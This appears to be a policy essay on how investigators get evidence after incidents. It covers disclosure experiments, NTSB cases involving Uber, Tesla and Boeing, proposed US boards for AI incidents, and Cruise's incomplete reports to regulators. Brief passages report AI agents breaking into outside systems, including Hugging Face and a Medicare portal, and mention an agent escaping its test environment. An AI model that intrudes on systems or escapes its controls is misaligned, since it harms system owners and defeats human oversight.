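In the 1973 experiment, both attorneys in a case drew on the same pool of facts at the same prices, so neither had secret evidence and a student who wanted more could always get it. After an AI incident, by contrast, the developer already has the facts and may lose money if others learn them.

An experiment by Michael Block, Jeffrey Parker, Olga Vyborna and Libor Dusek, published in the American Law and Economics Review in 2000, came closer to this situation. It gave one party a hidden fact and compared how often the fact came out under adversarial and inquisitorial procedures. The inquisitorial procedure reportedly revealed the fact more often when it was entirely private to that party, while the adversarial procedure did better when the opponent had some clue about it.

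This is roughly what one would expect, because an opponent has a strong motive to press for the truth but needs to know what to ask about. Services Australia could not have asked OpenAI a useful question about the Medicare breach, however much it wanted to win. A company whose server logs show an unfamiliar account copying files at 2 a.m. can ask who was running that account and what instructions it had. A judge or official has less motive than an opponent, but has no client and can ask both sides about everything.

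The two sets of experiments seem to disagree about whether opponents help because they tested different things. In 1973, motive was enough because any student willing to spend points got facts in return. The advocate with the weaker case had the stronger motive and found more. In the 2000 experiment, the opponent had to get the fact from someone who wanted to withhold it, and a motivated opponent without a lead found little. Most AI incidents look more like the 2000 experiment, at least until a victim finds a lead.

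### When the fact never comes out

Shin argued that adversarial procedure has its advantage when questioning reveals nothing decisive, because the arbitrator can hold silence against whichever side probably had the proof. Block and Parker tested this on cases where the decisive fact had stayed hidden, in *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making* (2000), published in final form as *Decision making in the absence of successful fact finding* (2004). Their decision-makers did not reason as Shin predicted. Those in the adversarial version were more inclined than those in the inquisitorial version to split the money at stake equally.

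A judge who splits the disputed amount rewards the side that hid evidence. Suppose an injured customer claims $10 million, and the developer has a log that would prove the whole claim. The developer pays $10 million if the log comes out, but only $5 million if it stays hidden and the judge splits the difference. If the judge instead held the missing log against the developer and awarded the full $10 million, the developer would gain nothing by hiding it.

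Real courts usually have to decide whether a defendant is liable before they set the amount, so they have less freedom to compromise than a student dividing a sum of money. The finding may apply better to settlements, where a mediator can propose any figure. But it undermines the assumption that a decision-maker will draw the right conclusion from silence without being told to. A written rule that puts the burden of proof on the developer, or lets a court presume what missing logs contained, would not rely on the judge to draw that conclusion.

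### Do people read silence as bad news?

Unravelling depends on the same inference. In the usual experiment, one player privately learns a number and either shows it or says nothing. The other player then guesses the number. The guesser earns more for a close guess, while the first player earns more when the guess is high.

Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, found that players who had to guess what informed players knew were not suspicious enough of silence, so the informed players did not always disclose. Suppose a regulator rates every silent developer at 0.4 on a safety scale from 0 to 1, when the silent developers' true scores are 0.1 and 0.3. Both gain by staying silent. A regulator who reasoned as the theory requires would lower its estimate below 0.3, and the developer at 0.3 would then be better off publishing.

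Jin and colleagues then changed only the feedback, telling players after each round what the silent ones had been hiding, and behaviour slowly moved to full disclosure. Regulators seldom get this kind of feedback. A regulator that accepts a developer's silence about an agent's failures may not learn for years, if ever, what the company knew. It could get feedback by inspecting a few silent companies at random and comparing what it finds with what it had assumed. Even then, learning would take longer than in the laboratory, where another round can follow within minutes.

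Benndorf, Kübler and Normann found almost full disclosure in an experiment where disclosing cost little and participants decided one after another. Deciding in turn probably helps because each player can see who has already disclosed instead of guessing what the others will do. If one AI developer began publishing its agents' incident logs, the others' silence might look worse than it does now. However, publishing logs is not always easy, since they can contain customers' data.

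An informed opponent can help too. In *Adversarial Competition, Expert Testimony, and Decision Making*, laboratory subjects made better decisions after hearing competing experts. This result went against the theory of cheap talk, which gives little reason to expect help from statements that people can make without penalty and nobody can verify. But an injured customer's expert may never have seen the agent's logs.

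### Students, small stakes and invented facts

How well these results apply to a large AI company depends on what they are used for. Arlen and Talley (2008), in *Experimental Law and Economics*, argue that the validity of an experiment depends on its purpose and on the theory of behaviour behind it. Students are reasonable subjects for testing whether people in general see through silence, but a poor basis for estimating what percentage of its damaging documents a company will hand over.

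The finding about slanted presentation probably transfers best to AI investigations. Law students with little to gain left out almost everything that hurt their side, and a company facing a large fine has a much stronger reason to do the same. But unlike the students, the company faces penalties for hiding evidence it has a legal duty to produce, so the experiment is a better guide to voluntary briefings than to discovery.

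The finding about search is shakier because it rests on 16 advocates and 16 neutral students in one of the three conditions. Diamond and Zeisel add that each student had a single case, while a working lawyer has many. A lawyer whose case starts badly may settle it and spend the time on a better one. After an AI incident, this criticism applies more to the injured person's lawyer than to the developer, who may well put a whole team on the one case.

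The invented facts were also tidier than real evidence. In the 1973 experiment, each fact was a finished statement, and eight law students had rated in advance which man it favoured. An AI agent's activity log may run to millions of lines, and someone has to work out what the agent was doing before anyone can say which side a line helps. Usually the developer's engineers can do that. Participants in the experiment could withhold a fact, but they could not delete it, leave it out of a search, or have a lawyer write the only clear explanation of it and then claim legal privilege.

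Diamond and Zeisel also thought the researchers had exaggerated the differences between the two procedures, and called some of the inquisitorial versions "parodies of the real world". In European courts, lawyers suggest most of the evidence and may question witnesses after the judge has finished. The replications in England, France and Germany do not settle this. In the one Diamond and Zeisel describe, students from all three countries and the US preferred the adversarial procedure, which is evidence about what people find fair, not about what brings out the truth.

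Damaska pointed out that the experiments omitted a feature of continental systems, in which a state agency collects most of the evidence and as a rule gives the court everything it finds. Opposing parties are often reluctant to show each other what they have, so he guessed that the court receives somewhat more information under the nonadversarial system, though it may be less reliable. The neutral students of 1973 had no such agency. They bought facts at the same prices as the advocates and could not demand any that were not for sale.

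## Accident boards and the proposed US board for AI incidents

An accident board can demand evidence, unlike the neutral students in the 1973 experiment, who could get only the facts that someone would sell them. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, is neutral and has strong powers, and several members of Congress want a similar board for AI incidents. The NTSB's investigations have included two crashes in which driving software was controlling the vehicle.

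### How the NTSB gets its evidence

The NTSB can issue subpoenas, enter premises and inspect records. Companies seldom make the board go to court to enforce a subpoena, so the power mostly works as a threat. However, a subpoena can only produce evidence that exists and that investigators can describe.

A company that joins an NTSB investigation becomes a party to it and lends technical staff to the groups that do the work, such as those for vehicle data and human performance. The company's engineers see evidence as it arrives and help establish the facts, but only the board's staff write the analysis. If investigators don't understand a code in a log, they can ask the engineer who wrote it. In return, the company learns early what went wrong, which it needs to know if other vehicles have the same fault.

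A company that helps the NTSB investigate an accident may also become a defendant. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, warned of this conflict of interest in *Safety in the Skies* (2000) and advised the NTSB to draw more on outside experts. Without saying anything false, a car manufacturer's engineers could focus an investigative group on the driver's mistakes instead of a design fault. In plane crashes, the airline, the pilots' union and the manufacturer often have competing interests, which gives them some reason to challenge one another's accounts. An AI incident may involve only the developer and the owner of the system its agent broke into.

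A party to an investigation cannot send a lawyer, or anyone who works for claimants or insurers, to represent it. This lets an engineer discuss a possible design error without a colleague interrupting to protect the company's position in court. But the company can still get legal advice about which documents to hand over, and a witness may bring a lawyer to an interview.

Before it finishes an investigation, the NTSB usually opens a public docket of factual reports, interview transcripts, photographs and data. A company that gives investigators an incomplete account must expect its own employees, its competitors and reporters to read it. But an engineer who knows that a transcript will become public may choose words more carefully. Publication could also reveal trade secrets. The law lets the board disclose them when safety requires it, but the board must normally notify the company and let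 it comment, and must protect confidentiality as far as it can.

The rule that keeps the board's report out of damages suits applies only to the final report, which gives the board's conclusions about the cause. Under the NTSB's regulations, investigators' factual reports are separate, and courts may admit them. An injured person's lawyer cannot show a jury the board's opinion that a braking system contributed to a crash, but can read the docket, see which engineer worked on the brakes and question that engineer under oath.

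### What Uber's software did in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The next day, Tempe's police chief told the San Francisco Chronicle that Uber was probably not at fault, because Herzberg had come out of the shadows. The chief had seen video from the car, but the police could not see how its driving system had worked internally.

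About two months later, the NTSB's preliminary report showed that the car had detected Herzberg roughly six seconds before the impact. At 1.3 seconds before the crash, the system determined that it needed to brake hard, but Uber had disabled emergency braking for when the computer was driving, to prevent erratic behaviour. Uber relied on the operator to step in, and the system did not alert her.

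The docket, which the NTSB opened in November 2019, explained why six seconds had not been enough:

- The software classified Herzberg as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle, and switched between them several times.
- Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not work out that she was crossing the car's path.
- The design did not allow for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.
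- When the software did recognise the danger, 1.2 seconds before impact, a feature called action suppression made it wait for one second, in case of a false alarm.

The docket also recorded 37 crashes and other incidents in the previous 18 months involving Uber test vehicles that were driving themselves. In 33 of them, another vehicle had hit the Uber car. Volvo, which built the car, had simulated the crash with its own automatic braking, which Uber had switched off. The car avoided hitting Herzberg in 17 of 20 simulations.

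To find the one-second delay, investigators needed the car's recorded data, an explanation of the software and staff who would answer questions about both, because nobody outside Uber could have found it from the video. The NTSB named the operator's distraction by a television show she was streaming on her phone as the probable cause, but it also blamed Uber for assessing safety risks and supervising its operators poorly.

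Uber had reasons to cooperate that an AI developer may lack. Someone had died on a public road, the police already had the car, and Uber wanted permission to resume testing. It had also settled with members of Herzberg's family within days of the crash, so it had less to fear from a lawsuit. The case shows what investigators can learn when a company cooperates, but it is little evidence of how the NTSB would have fared against a company determined to withhold information.

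A company's internal warnings can be as important as its logs, and a damaging one from Uber became public through the press. In December 2018, almost a year before the docket opened, the news site The Information published an email in which an Uber manager, Robbie Miller, had warned executives about the test programme's safety a few days before the crash.

### Tesla's quarrel with the board

Five days after the Tempe crash, a Tesla Model X using the company's Autopilot driver-assistance system hit a highway barrier in Mountain View, California, and killed its driver, Walter Huang. Tesla joined the NTSB's investigation. A week after the crash, it published some of the car's recorded data, saying that the driver's hands "were not detected on the wheel for six seconds prior to the collision". It added that he had received several visual warnings and one audible warning earlier in the drive.

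Parties to an NTSB investigation agree not to release information about it without permission. In April, the board removed Tesla as a party for breaking this agreement, saying that incomplete releases lead to speculation and wrong assumptions about the cause of a crash. Tesla said it had already withdrawn because the agreement would have stopped it from telling the public about Autopilot's safety.

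The board's preliminary report in June gave a fuller account of the same data. The warnings had come more than 15 minutes before the crash. The car had detected Huang's hands on the wheel for 34 of the last 60 seconds. It had also steered left, out of its lane, and had sped up from 62 to almost 71 miles per hour in the last three seconds, without braking. Tesla's statement was true as far as it went, but it left out the facts that counted against the car. This selective disclosure could be recognised only because another body had the data.

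After Tesla's removal, the NTSB continued its investigation and kept its power to demand records. In 2020 it concluded that Autopilot had steered the car towards the barrier because of the system's limitations, and that Huang had not responded, probably because he was distracted by a game on his phone and relied too much on Autopilot. Tesla lost its place in the working groups and its early view of the evidence, but a company that cares more about the first week's headlines may accept those losses.

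The board had its own reason to avoid a break with Tesla, since it had earlier acknowledged that it needed the company's help to decode the data in the car. The 2024 law lets the NTSB demand whatever it needs to read a recording, which makes it less dependent on a company's goodwill. A board for AI incidents would need a similar power to read agents' logs.

### The records Boeing could not find

A missing record causes a different problem from a withheld one. On 5 January 2024, a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew off an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX 9 shortly after take-off from Portland, Oregon. Investigators found that four bolts meant to hold it in place were missing when the plane left the factory.

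Boeing's workers had opened the plug in September 2023 to let a supplier's staff repair some rivets. Boeing's procedures required a record of that work, which would have shown who removed the bolts and prompted an inspection after someone put them back. Boeing could not produce one. The best evidence was a photograph showing the plug back in place with bolts missing. Boeing employees had attached it to a text message about the plane's interior, so a request limited to formal maintenance records would have missed it.

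On 6 March, the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, told a Senate committee that Boeing still had not given investigators the names of the 25 people on the team that handled the doors. "It's absurd that two months later we don't have that," she said. Boeing supplied the list later that day, after weeks of contact with investigators had not produced it. The company said it had given investigators some names early on and had only recently received the request for the full list.

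A week later, Homendy wrote to the senators that Boeing had overwritten the security video from the time of the work. The plane's cockpit recording was also lost, because the recorder kept only two hours of sound and nobody had stopped it in time. Both deletions were routine, and a subpoena could not reverse them. Homendy also worried that the search for names would make workers afraid to speak to investigators, and said the board wanted to understand what had happened, not to punish anyone.

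In June 2024, a Boeing executive discussed the investigation with reporters at a factory briefing. The NTSB said that Boeing had "blatantly violated" its agreement. After Tesla's complete departure from an earlier investigation, the NTSB let Boeing remain a party but cut off its access to the information the investigation produced, barred it from questioning witnesses at the public hearing in August, and said it would subpoena any further records. It also told the Justice Department about the violation. The department had already found that Boeing had broken the terms of an earlier agreement over two fatal crashes and was deciding whether to prosecute.

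The sanction was for releasing information, and the board has no comparable penalty for a company that never created a record. The final report did not establish who had removed the bolts, but it did explain why the mistake was likely. Only one of the door team's 24 members had opened such a plug before, and he was on holiday. The NTSB found that Boeing had failed to give its workers adequate training, guidance and supervision. Investigators can often establish why an organisation failed even when evidence about an individual has been lost. This is more useful to a body that makes safety recommendations than to a prosecutor.

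### A board that could only ask

The closest precedent for an AI board, the Cyber Safety Review Board, had none of these compulsory powers. President Biden established it in 2021 to examine serious computer intrusions. Senator Gary Peters compared its role to the NTSB's when he opened a U.S. Senate hearing on it in January 2024. Its members were officials and security experts from private companies who did the work alongside their regular jobs. It could ask companies for information but could not issue subpoenas.

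Its strongest report, published in April 2024, covered a 2023 intrusion into Microsoft's email service. Hackers linked to China had obtained one of Microsoft's signing keys, which let them forge the credentials that prove who a user is. They read the email of more than 500 people at 22 organisations, including the US commerce secretary. The State Department discovered the intrusion using detailed logs it had paid extra for, and told Microsoft.

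In September 2023, Microsoft said publicly that the hackers had probably got the key from a crash dump, a file a computer saves when a program fails, that had ended up where they could reach it. Microsoft later told the board that it had not found any crash dump containing the key. It did not correct its public explanation until March 2024, after the board had repeatedly asked whether it planned to. The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture needed an overhaul.

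The board therefore corrected a misleading public account through questioning alone, and Microsoft cooperated throughout. It helped that Microsoft sells a great deal to the US government, so officials could hurt its business without a subpoena. It also helped that the State Department had its own logs, and that Microsoft had already published a theory, so the board knew what to ask. The board never learned how the hackers obtained the key. Microsoft said it did not know either, and the board had to take its word because it had no power to search.

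The Department of Homeland Security sought a firmer basis for the board in *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2023), which would have written it into the Homeland Security Act, but Congress did not pass the bill. In January 2025, the new administration dismissed the members of the department's advisory committees, including this board, which was reviewing Salt Typhoon, a Chinese campaign against US telecoms companies. ExecutiveGov's *Senators Call for Reestablishment of Cyber Attack Investigation Group* reported that four Democratic senators had asked the department to reinstate the board. The board never published a report on Salt Typhoon.

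### The bills of 2026

Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations Act on 24 September 2026, after several cases in which AI agents had broken into outside systems. Johnson (2026), in *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*, describes the problem as one of control. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic give some outside groups access, but the developers set its scope, terms and timing. OpenAI gave such access after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face.

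The president would appoint the board's five members to five-year terms, with the Senate's approval, and no more than three could belong to the same party. The board could subpoena witnesses and would have its own engineers, malware analysts and forensic experts. It would be separate from regulators and would not assign fault or legal liability. According to ExecutiveGov, the board could also subpoena information and evidence, and it would have to publish its findings and recommendations.

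An AI incident board would need technical staff as much as subpoena power. If its staff could not read an AI agent's logs, the board would have to ask the developer to interpret them, as the NTSB had to ask Tesla. The Cyber Safety Review Board borrowed its experts from companies, some of which competed with those under review.

The board's remit may be narrow. Johnson describes it as agent-led hacks that affect federal information systems or critical infrastructure, such as power or communications. ExecutiveGov's description includes other systems, "particularly" those that support critical infrastructure. The Australian Medicare breach involved a foreign government's portal, so it might not qualify under either description, even though a US company's agent carried it out. An AI system that gave dangerous medical advice without hacking anything would clearly fall outside the remit.

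The bill covers near misses, which the EU's serious-incident reports leave out. It would set up a voluntary, anonymised reporting system for organisations and individuals, so an engineer could report an event that their company had decided not to disclose. Aviation has a similar system, which NASA has run since 1976. NASA staff can call the pilot who sent a report before they remove the identifying details. A pilot who reports an accidental violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator.

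Reports would be harder to keep anonymous in a reporting system for AI incidents than in one for aviation. Thousands of pilots fly the same type of aircraft, but only a handful of companies run the most advanced agents, so one unusual detail could reveal which company, or even which team, a report came from. Because people choose whether to file them, voluntary reports are also better for discovering new kinds of failure than for counting how often failures happen.

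On 18 November, Representatives Morgan Luttrell, a Texas Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, introduced an alternative, the ROOT CAUSE Act. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents* reports that the bill's National Cyber and AI Investigations Board would sit inside the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of the Department of Homeland Security that helps protect government and private networks. The board would have no regulatory or enforcement powers. The bill has rules on accessing information and protecting sensitive material, but the article does not mention subpoenas.

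The proposed board would need a majority vote to open an investigation and would have to publish its criteria for choosing cases, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*. Published criteria make it harder for the board to pass over a well-connected company. But a vote takes time, and some records disappear within 30 days, so the board would need to be able to send preservation notices before it voted. The board would also sit inside CISA, which could make it awkward to investigate cases in which CISA had missed a warning.

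The two accounts of the ROOT CAUSE Act differ on lawsuits. Infosecurity Magazine says that the board's reviews would not assign civil or criminal liability, which would leave courts free to reach their own conclusions. ExecutiveGov says that nobody would face liability based on the board's findings, which sounds more like a limit on how the findings can be used. The difference would matter to a developer's lawyer deciding how much an engineer should say. For Markey's bill, Johnson reports only that the board itself would not assign liability. That protection is weaker than the NTSB's, because a plaintiff could still read the board's report to a jury.

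| | NTSB | Cyber Safety Review Board | Markey's bill | ROOT CAUSE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where it sits | Independent agency | Homeland Security, by executive order | Independent board | Inside CISA |
| Power to compel evidence | Entry, inspection and subpoena | None | Subpoena | None reported |
| Use in lawsuits | Final report barred from damages suits | No special rule | Board assigns no liability | Accounts differ |

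As these outlets describe them, neither bill includes the NTSB's right to enter and inspect, so an AI board would depend on developers to search their own documents. The accounts also don't explain how either board would handle trade secrets, beyond the ROOT CAUSE Act's general promise to protect sensitive material. This will matter in practice early on, because a full report on how an agent escaped its test environment could also show how to repeat the escape.

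A third bill, from July (U.S. Senate, 2026), would create an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal body that sets technical standards. The institute's director, the commerce secretary and CISA's director would each choose members, so the board would depend more on the administration than Markey's board.

Both investigation bills were introduced late in a Congress that ends on 3 January 2027. If they are not law by then, they will lapse and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in the next Congress. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both chambers from that date, and with them the power to issue congressional subpoenas. Democratic control helps Markey's version, but it may also make a new law less urgent, since committees will be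 able to demand developers' records without one. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) quotes Markey joking on election night about the forests needed to print all the subpoenas. *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Republicans complain that federal agencies are not enforcing the laws they already have.

A statute would give an AI incident board only partial protection from a hostile administration. Abolishing a statutory board takes an act of Congress, whereas the Cyber Safety Review Board lost all its members through a memo. But the White House removed the NTSB's vice chair, Alvin Brown, in May 2025, even though the NTSB has had a statute for half a century.

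### Whether protection from lawsuits buys candour

The case for a use restriction is that engineers who fear a lawsuit will say little, and the next accident may then have the same cause. In the model of costly disclosure, every company with a safety score below 0.2 stayed silent when publishing cost 0.1. If fear of lawsuits accounts for half that cost and a use restriction removes it, the threshold falls to 0.1 and half as many companies stay silent.

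Opponents reply that the protection encouraging this candour hurts injured people, since some will give up rather than prove the mistake again at their own expense. Lawsuits also give companies a reason to be careful. Markey argues for his board on the grounds that the public "cannot depend on companies with little incentive to disclose their failures", but such companies may accept the protection and still give vague answers.

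The NTSB's rule protects too little to settle the dispute. It bars the board's conclusions from civil trials but allows the facts, and it does not prevent criminal prosecution. Arizona prosecutors charged the operator of the Uber car, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The rule covered Tesla and Boeing, yet both broke their agreements with the board to give the press their own version of events. The rule may have made individual engineers more open in interviews, but nobody can compare those interviews with ones held without it.

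An English case suggests a better place to draw the line. After a vintage jet crashed at the Shoreham air show in 2015, killing 11 people, the police asked for the air accident investigators' material on the pilot, who had survived. In 2016, the High Court allowed the release of film from cockpit cameras but not the pilot's statements to investigators, reasoning that releasing the statements would discourage people from speaking to investigators in future. The film existed whether or not the pilot cooperated, so releasing it did not penalise him for talking.

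For an AI incident, this would mean that courts and prosecutors could still obtain activity logs, test results and messages written before the incident, while an engineer's later explanation to the board would be protected. A developer could not keep a log from the courts by giving it to the board first. Some items would be hard to classify, such as a reconstruction of the agent's behaviour that the developer's engineers wrote for the board but would have needed anyway.

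Legal protection for witnesses can also make it easier to compel their testimony. Australia's transport accident investigators can require people to answer questions even if the answers incriminate them, but the law then bars the use of those answers against them in court. A reluctant engineer therefore has less to fear from answering and cannot refuse on the grounds of self-incrimination. A US witness can refuse on those grounds, so a board that cannot offer protection may get nothing from the people who know most. The Australian rule protects only the individual, and anyone else with the power to demand the company's documents can still do so.

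## The Cruise robotaxi crash and the partial account given to regulators

Officials need time to use their powers to compel evidence, so in the first hours after an accident they mostly depend on what the company chooses to tell them. On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a company mostly owned by General Motors (GM), badly injured a woman in San Francisco. Cruise staff contacted several regulators and city agencies the next day, but discussed the worst part of the accident only with officials who had noticed it themselves.

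At about 9:30 p.m., a Nissan with a human driver hit the woman as she crossed a road and threw her into the path of the Cruise car, which ran over her. The Nissan's driver fled. The Cruise car stopped for less than a tenth of a second. Its software had wrongly registered a side collision and told the car to pull over, so it drove on about 20 feet with the woman trapped underneath.

The law firm Quinn Emanuel later reconstructed how Cruise's staff handled the aftermath, using more than 205,000 documents and interviews with 88 current and former employees and contractors. Cruise filed the resulting report with a state regulator (Cruise, 2024).

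### What the staff knew by the next morning

A contractor who went to the scene photographed a trail of blood that showed how far the car had travelled. At 3:45 a.m., Cruise's director of systems integrity, an engineer, posted in a chat channel with 77 employees that the car had moved after the impact. When a colleague asked whether the woman had been underneath it at the time, he replied that he believed so. More than 100 people attended a 6 a.m. crisis meeting that covered the dragging. At 6:28 a.m., staff received a link to a 45-second video of the dragging from nine of the car's cameras. The video had been ready since 2:14 a.m., but Cruise's system did not alert anyone until it had processed the rest of the car's data.

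By then, senior staff were preoccupied with the press. The first news stories and a fire department statement had blamed Cruise's car and left out the Nissan. One executive wrote that the company was "under siege".

### What reporters heard

Shortly after midnight, Cruise's communications team, which did not yet know that the car had dragged the woman, drafted a line for reporters saying that it "came to a complete stop immediately" after hitting her. At 6:45 a.m., senior leaders discussed whether to correct the company's public account and decided not to. An employee wrote in a message that they were leaning towards not sharing more "unless we're backed into a corner".

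Well into the afternoon, Cruise staff kept telling reporters that the car had come to a complete stop, and showed them a 21-second video that ended before the dragging. The car had stopped, but only for a moment. When a Forbes reporter asked on 5 October whether the car had dragged the woman, Cruise decided not to answer. The head of communications believed the company had to inform its regulators but had no obligation to the press.

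### What three regulators heard

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency that regulates vehicle safety, accepted Cruise's offer of a briefing and asked by email for an account of how the car had moved before the crash and "following impact". As the Cruise team prepared, its deputy general counsel called the car's second movement the "biggest issue", and colleagues drafted an answer in case NHTSA raised it. But they planned to play the full video and wait for questions. Several employees told Quinn Emanuel that the video was supposed to be clear without explanation.

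At the meeting, the engineer's home internet connection kept interrupting the video. By some accounts, he also paused it after the impact to take questions and forgot to restart it. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. The officials thanked the team, and one said that a video was worth a thousand words. Afterwards, a Cruise lawyer wrote to a colleague that the video had cut out before the car started moving again, and that he expected questions once NHTSA had the full version. Cruise sent the full video at 1:40 p.m.

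The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues permits for driverless cars. At 8:28 a.m., Cruise's head of government affairs emailed the DMV's director a summary of the accident that left out the dragging. At a meeting three hours later, the same engineer played a video, again with connection trouble. All but one of the Cruise participants recalled him showing the full version, but the DMV's officials said the footage ended when the car first stopped. Cruise's security staff examined his computer but could not settle the question. Quinn Emanuel found some evidence that two senior employees were relieved that the DMV had not noticed the dragging.

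A Cruise employee told the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates passenger services, about the accident by telephone. He followed approved talking points that did not mention the dragging. He says he offered to show the video and the CPUC's analyst declined, but she has sworn that he made no such offer.

### How the dragging came out

Cruise's last briefing on 3 October was with the city's police, fire and transport agencies. This time the video played properly, as many as six times. The officials asked whether the car had moved with the woman underneath it, and Cruise's staff said it had. Two Cruise employees there had never seen the full video and were as surprised as the officials. One compared seeing the car move off again to a "jolt of lightning".

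Within a day or so, the president of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors knew about the dragging and told Forbes, which published the story on 6 October. The DMV said it learned of the car's second movement from another government agency, which it did not name. On 10 October, the DMV asked Cruise in writing for the full nine-camera recording. Three days later, Cruise showed the department a longer video from six cameras, which left out the lower front angles that showed the impact and the dragging most clearly. A DMV official said this was not the video the department had seen before. Cruise uploaded the 45-second version that day.

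The CPUC got the video by sending a formal request for information on 5 October. Cruise replied on 19 October, the deadline. Its written answer said the car had pulled out of its lane to reach a "minimal risk condition", an industry term for a safe stop, and did not mention the woman underneath. The accompanying video showed the car dragging her.

NHTSA told Cruise on 13 October that it had discovered the dragging by watching the video, and it opened an investigation three days later. All three regulators had the video by the time the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, but the suspension led to new evidence about how Cruise had handled the disclosure. Cruise publicly acknowledged the dragging that day, and the next day it hired Quinn Emanuel to find out who had known what. The DMV would not consider lifting the suspension until Cruise explained in detail why it had not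 shared complete and unedited data at the start.

### Why the partial account worked at first

A sceptical regulator would have assumed that anything Cruise left out was bad news, which is the inference unravelling depends on. NHTSA had particularly good reason to assume this, because it had asked in writing about the car's movements after the impact and received no answer. One direct question would probably have been enough, since Cruise's team had a reply ready. The city officials who asked such a question got a truthful answer.

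But the officials did not think Cruise was withholding anything. The company had volunteered distressing footage within hours, and it apparently did not occur to them that the recording might continue. Unlike Milgrom's suspicious buyer, they did not know how much evidence there was. An official who knows that a car records continuously can ask for everything it recorded until its systems were switched off, which is roughly what the DMV requested a week later.

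Outsiders could have worked out without Cruise's help that the car moved after hitting the woman. One of Cruise's engineers pointed out that anyone could compare the point of impact with social media footage of where the car ended up.

Regulators' trust in Cruise also played a part. After a tense meeting on 16 October, at which officials accused Cruise of misleading them, the company's vice president of government affairs wrote to colleagues that regulators "rely on us a lot more than we anticipate". The officials had become more wary by then, as had the players who got feedback in the experiments by Jin and colleagues. At the meeting on 13 October, one DMV official had asked whether Cruise had skipped part of the video.

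### How a written duty made the omission a crime

NHTSA's Standing General Order, first issued in 2021, required Cruise to report the crash in writing within a day, with updates after 10 and 30 days. The order applies only to companies that NHTSA has named and served with it. It covers makers and operators of automated driving systems, which drive the car themselves, and of driver-assistance systems, which steer and brake while a human supervises. A crash counts if the system was engaged at any point from 30 seconds before the crash until it ended.

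The form called for "a written description of the pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". A paralegal who did not know about the dragging drafted the first report and sent it for approval to two lawyers who did know and had attended the NHTSA briefing that morning. The revised version changed "launching" the pedestrian to "deflecting" her but still omitted the dragging. Cruise filed it at 2:37 p.m., about an hour after sending NHTSA the video.

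Before filing the 10-day report, the paralegal asked colleagues whether there was any news, particularly about the woman's condition. One replied that there was none, referring only to her condition, and the report told NHTSA that there were no updates. The 30-day report finally included the dragging, after GM pressed for it. Some employees had believed they only had to notify NHTSA that a crash had happened. Quinn Emanuel disagreed, because the instructions plainly covered events after the crash.

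In November 2024, Cruise admitted to a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. The report was false because it left out information the form had asked for. Under a deferred prosecution agreement, prosecutors agreed to hold off for three years if Cruise paid a fine, cooperated with investigations, set up a safety compliance programme and reported on it annually. If Cruise breaks the agreement, they can pursue the original charge.

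| Authority | Grounds | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| DMV, October 2023 | The car's unsafe behaviour, and an omission that hindered oversight | Immediate suspension of driverless permits |
| CPUC, December 2023 | Alleged incomplete information and misleading public comments | Cruise offered to pay $75,000 |
| NHTSA, September 2024 | Incomplete crash reports | $1.5 million fine |
| Justice Department, November 2024 | A false record in a federal investigation | $500,000 fine and a three-year agreement |

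*Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report* (2024) gives the amount of NHTSA's fine. CarPro reported that Cruise also had to submit a plan for complying with the order. The CPUC's complaint about public comments concerned a 24 October blog post in which Cruise said it had "proactively shared information" with regulators. The CPUC had received the video five days earlier, after requesting it.

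Prosecutors had the report's text on file, so they did not have to work out what officials had seen on a faltering screen. The DMV had no such document. Its crash form included a written narrative, but Cruise understood the form to apply only to cars on a testing permit, and this car was on a permit for commercial use. The DMV could still punish the omission because its rules let it suspend a company whose acts or omissions make testing an unreasonable risk to the public.

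The suspension probably hurt Cruise far more than the fines. The company had to stop driverless operations in California, soon paused them everywhere, and recalled 950 vehicles. In December 2023 it cut 24% of its workforce. It is hard to say how much of this resulted from the omission, because the car's behaviour was also a ground for the suspension.

### What has changed in the reporting order

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since June 2025, extended the one-day reporting deadline to five calendar days. The deadline applies to crashes that kill someone, send someone to hospital, set off an air bag or involve a pedestrian, cyclist or other person outside a car. For fully automated systems, it also covers crashes in which a vehicle has to be towed. Companies report less serious crashes involving automated systems monthly, usually only if the damage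 is likely to exceed $1,000 or the automated vehicle hit something.

Under this version, Cruise's report would have been due on 7 October, the day after the Forbes story. A company with five days to report has less excuse for an incomplete account, but an agency that relies on the report has to wait longer.

NHTSA also dropped the scheduled updates. Companies now file an update only when they learn something materially new or different, and it is due by the 15th of the following month. This spares companies a form when nothing has changed, but it also removes a reason to look at the first account again. The old schedule made Cruise return to its report twice, and Cruise corrected the report the second time. Under the new rule, a company that left out a fact it already knew has nothing new to report, although the order does tell companies to contact NHTSA as soon as possible about an error.

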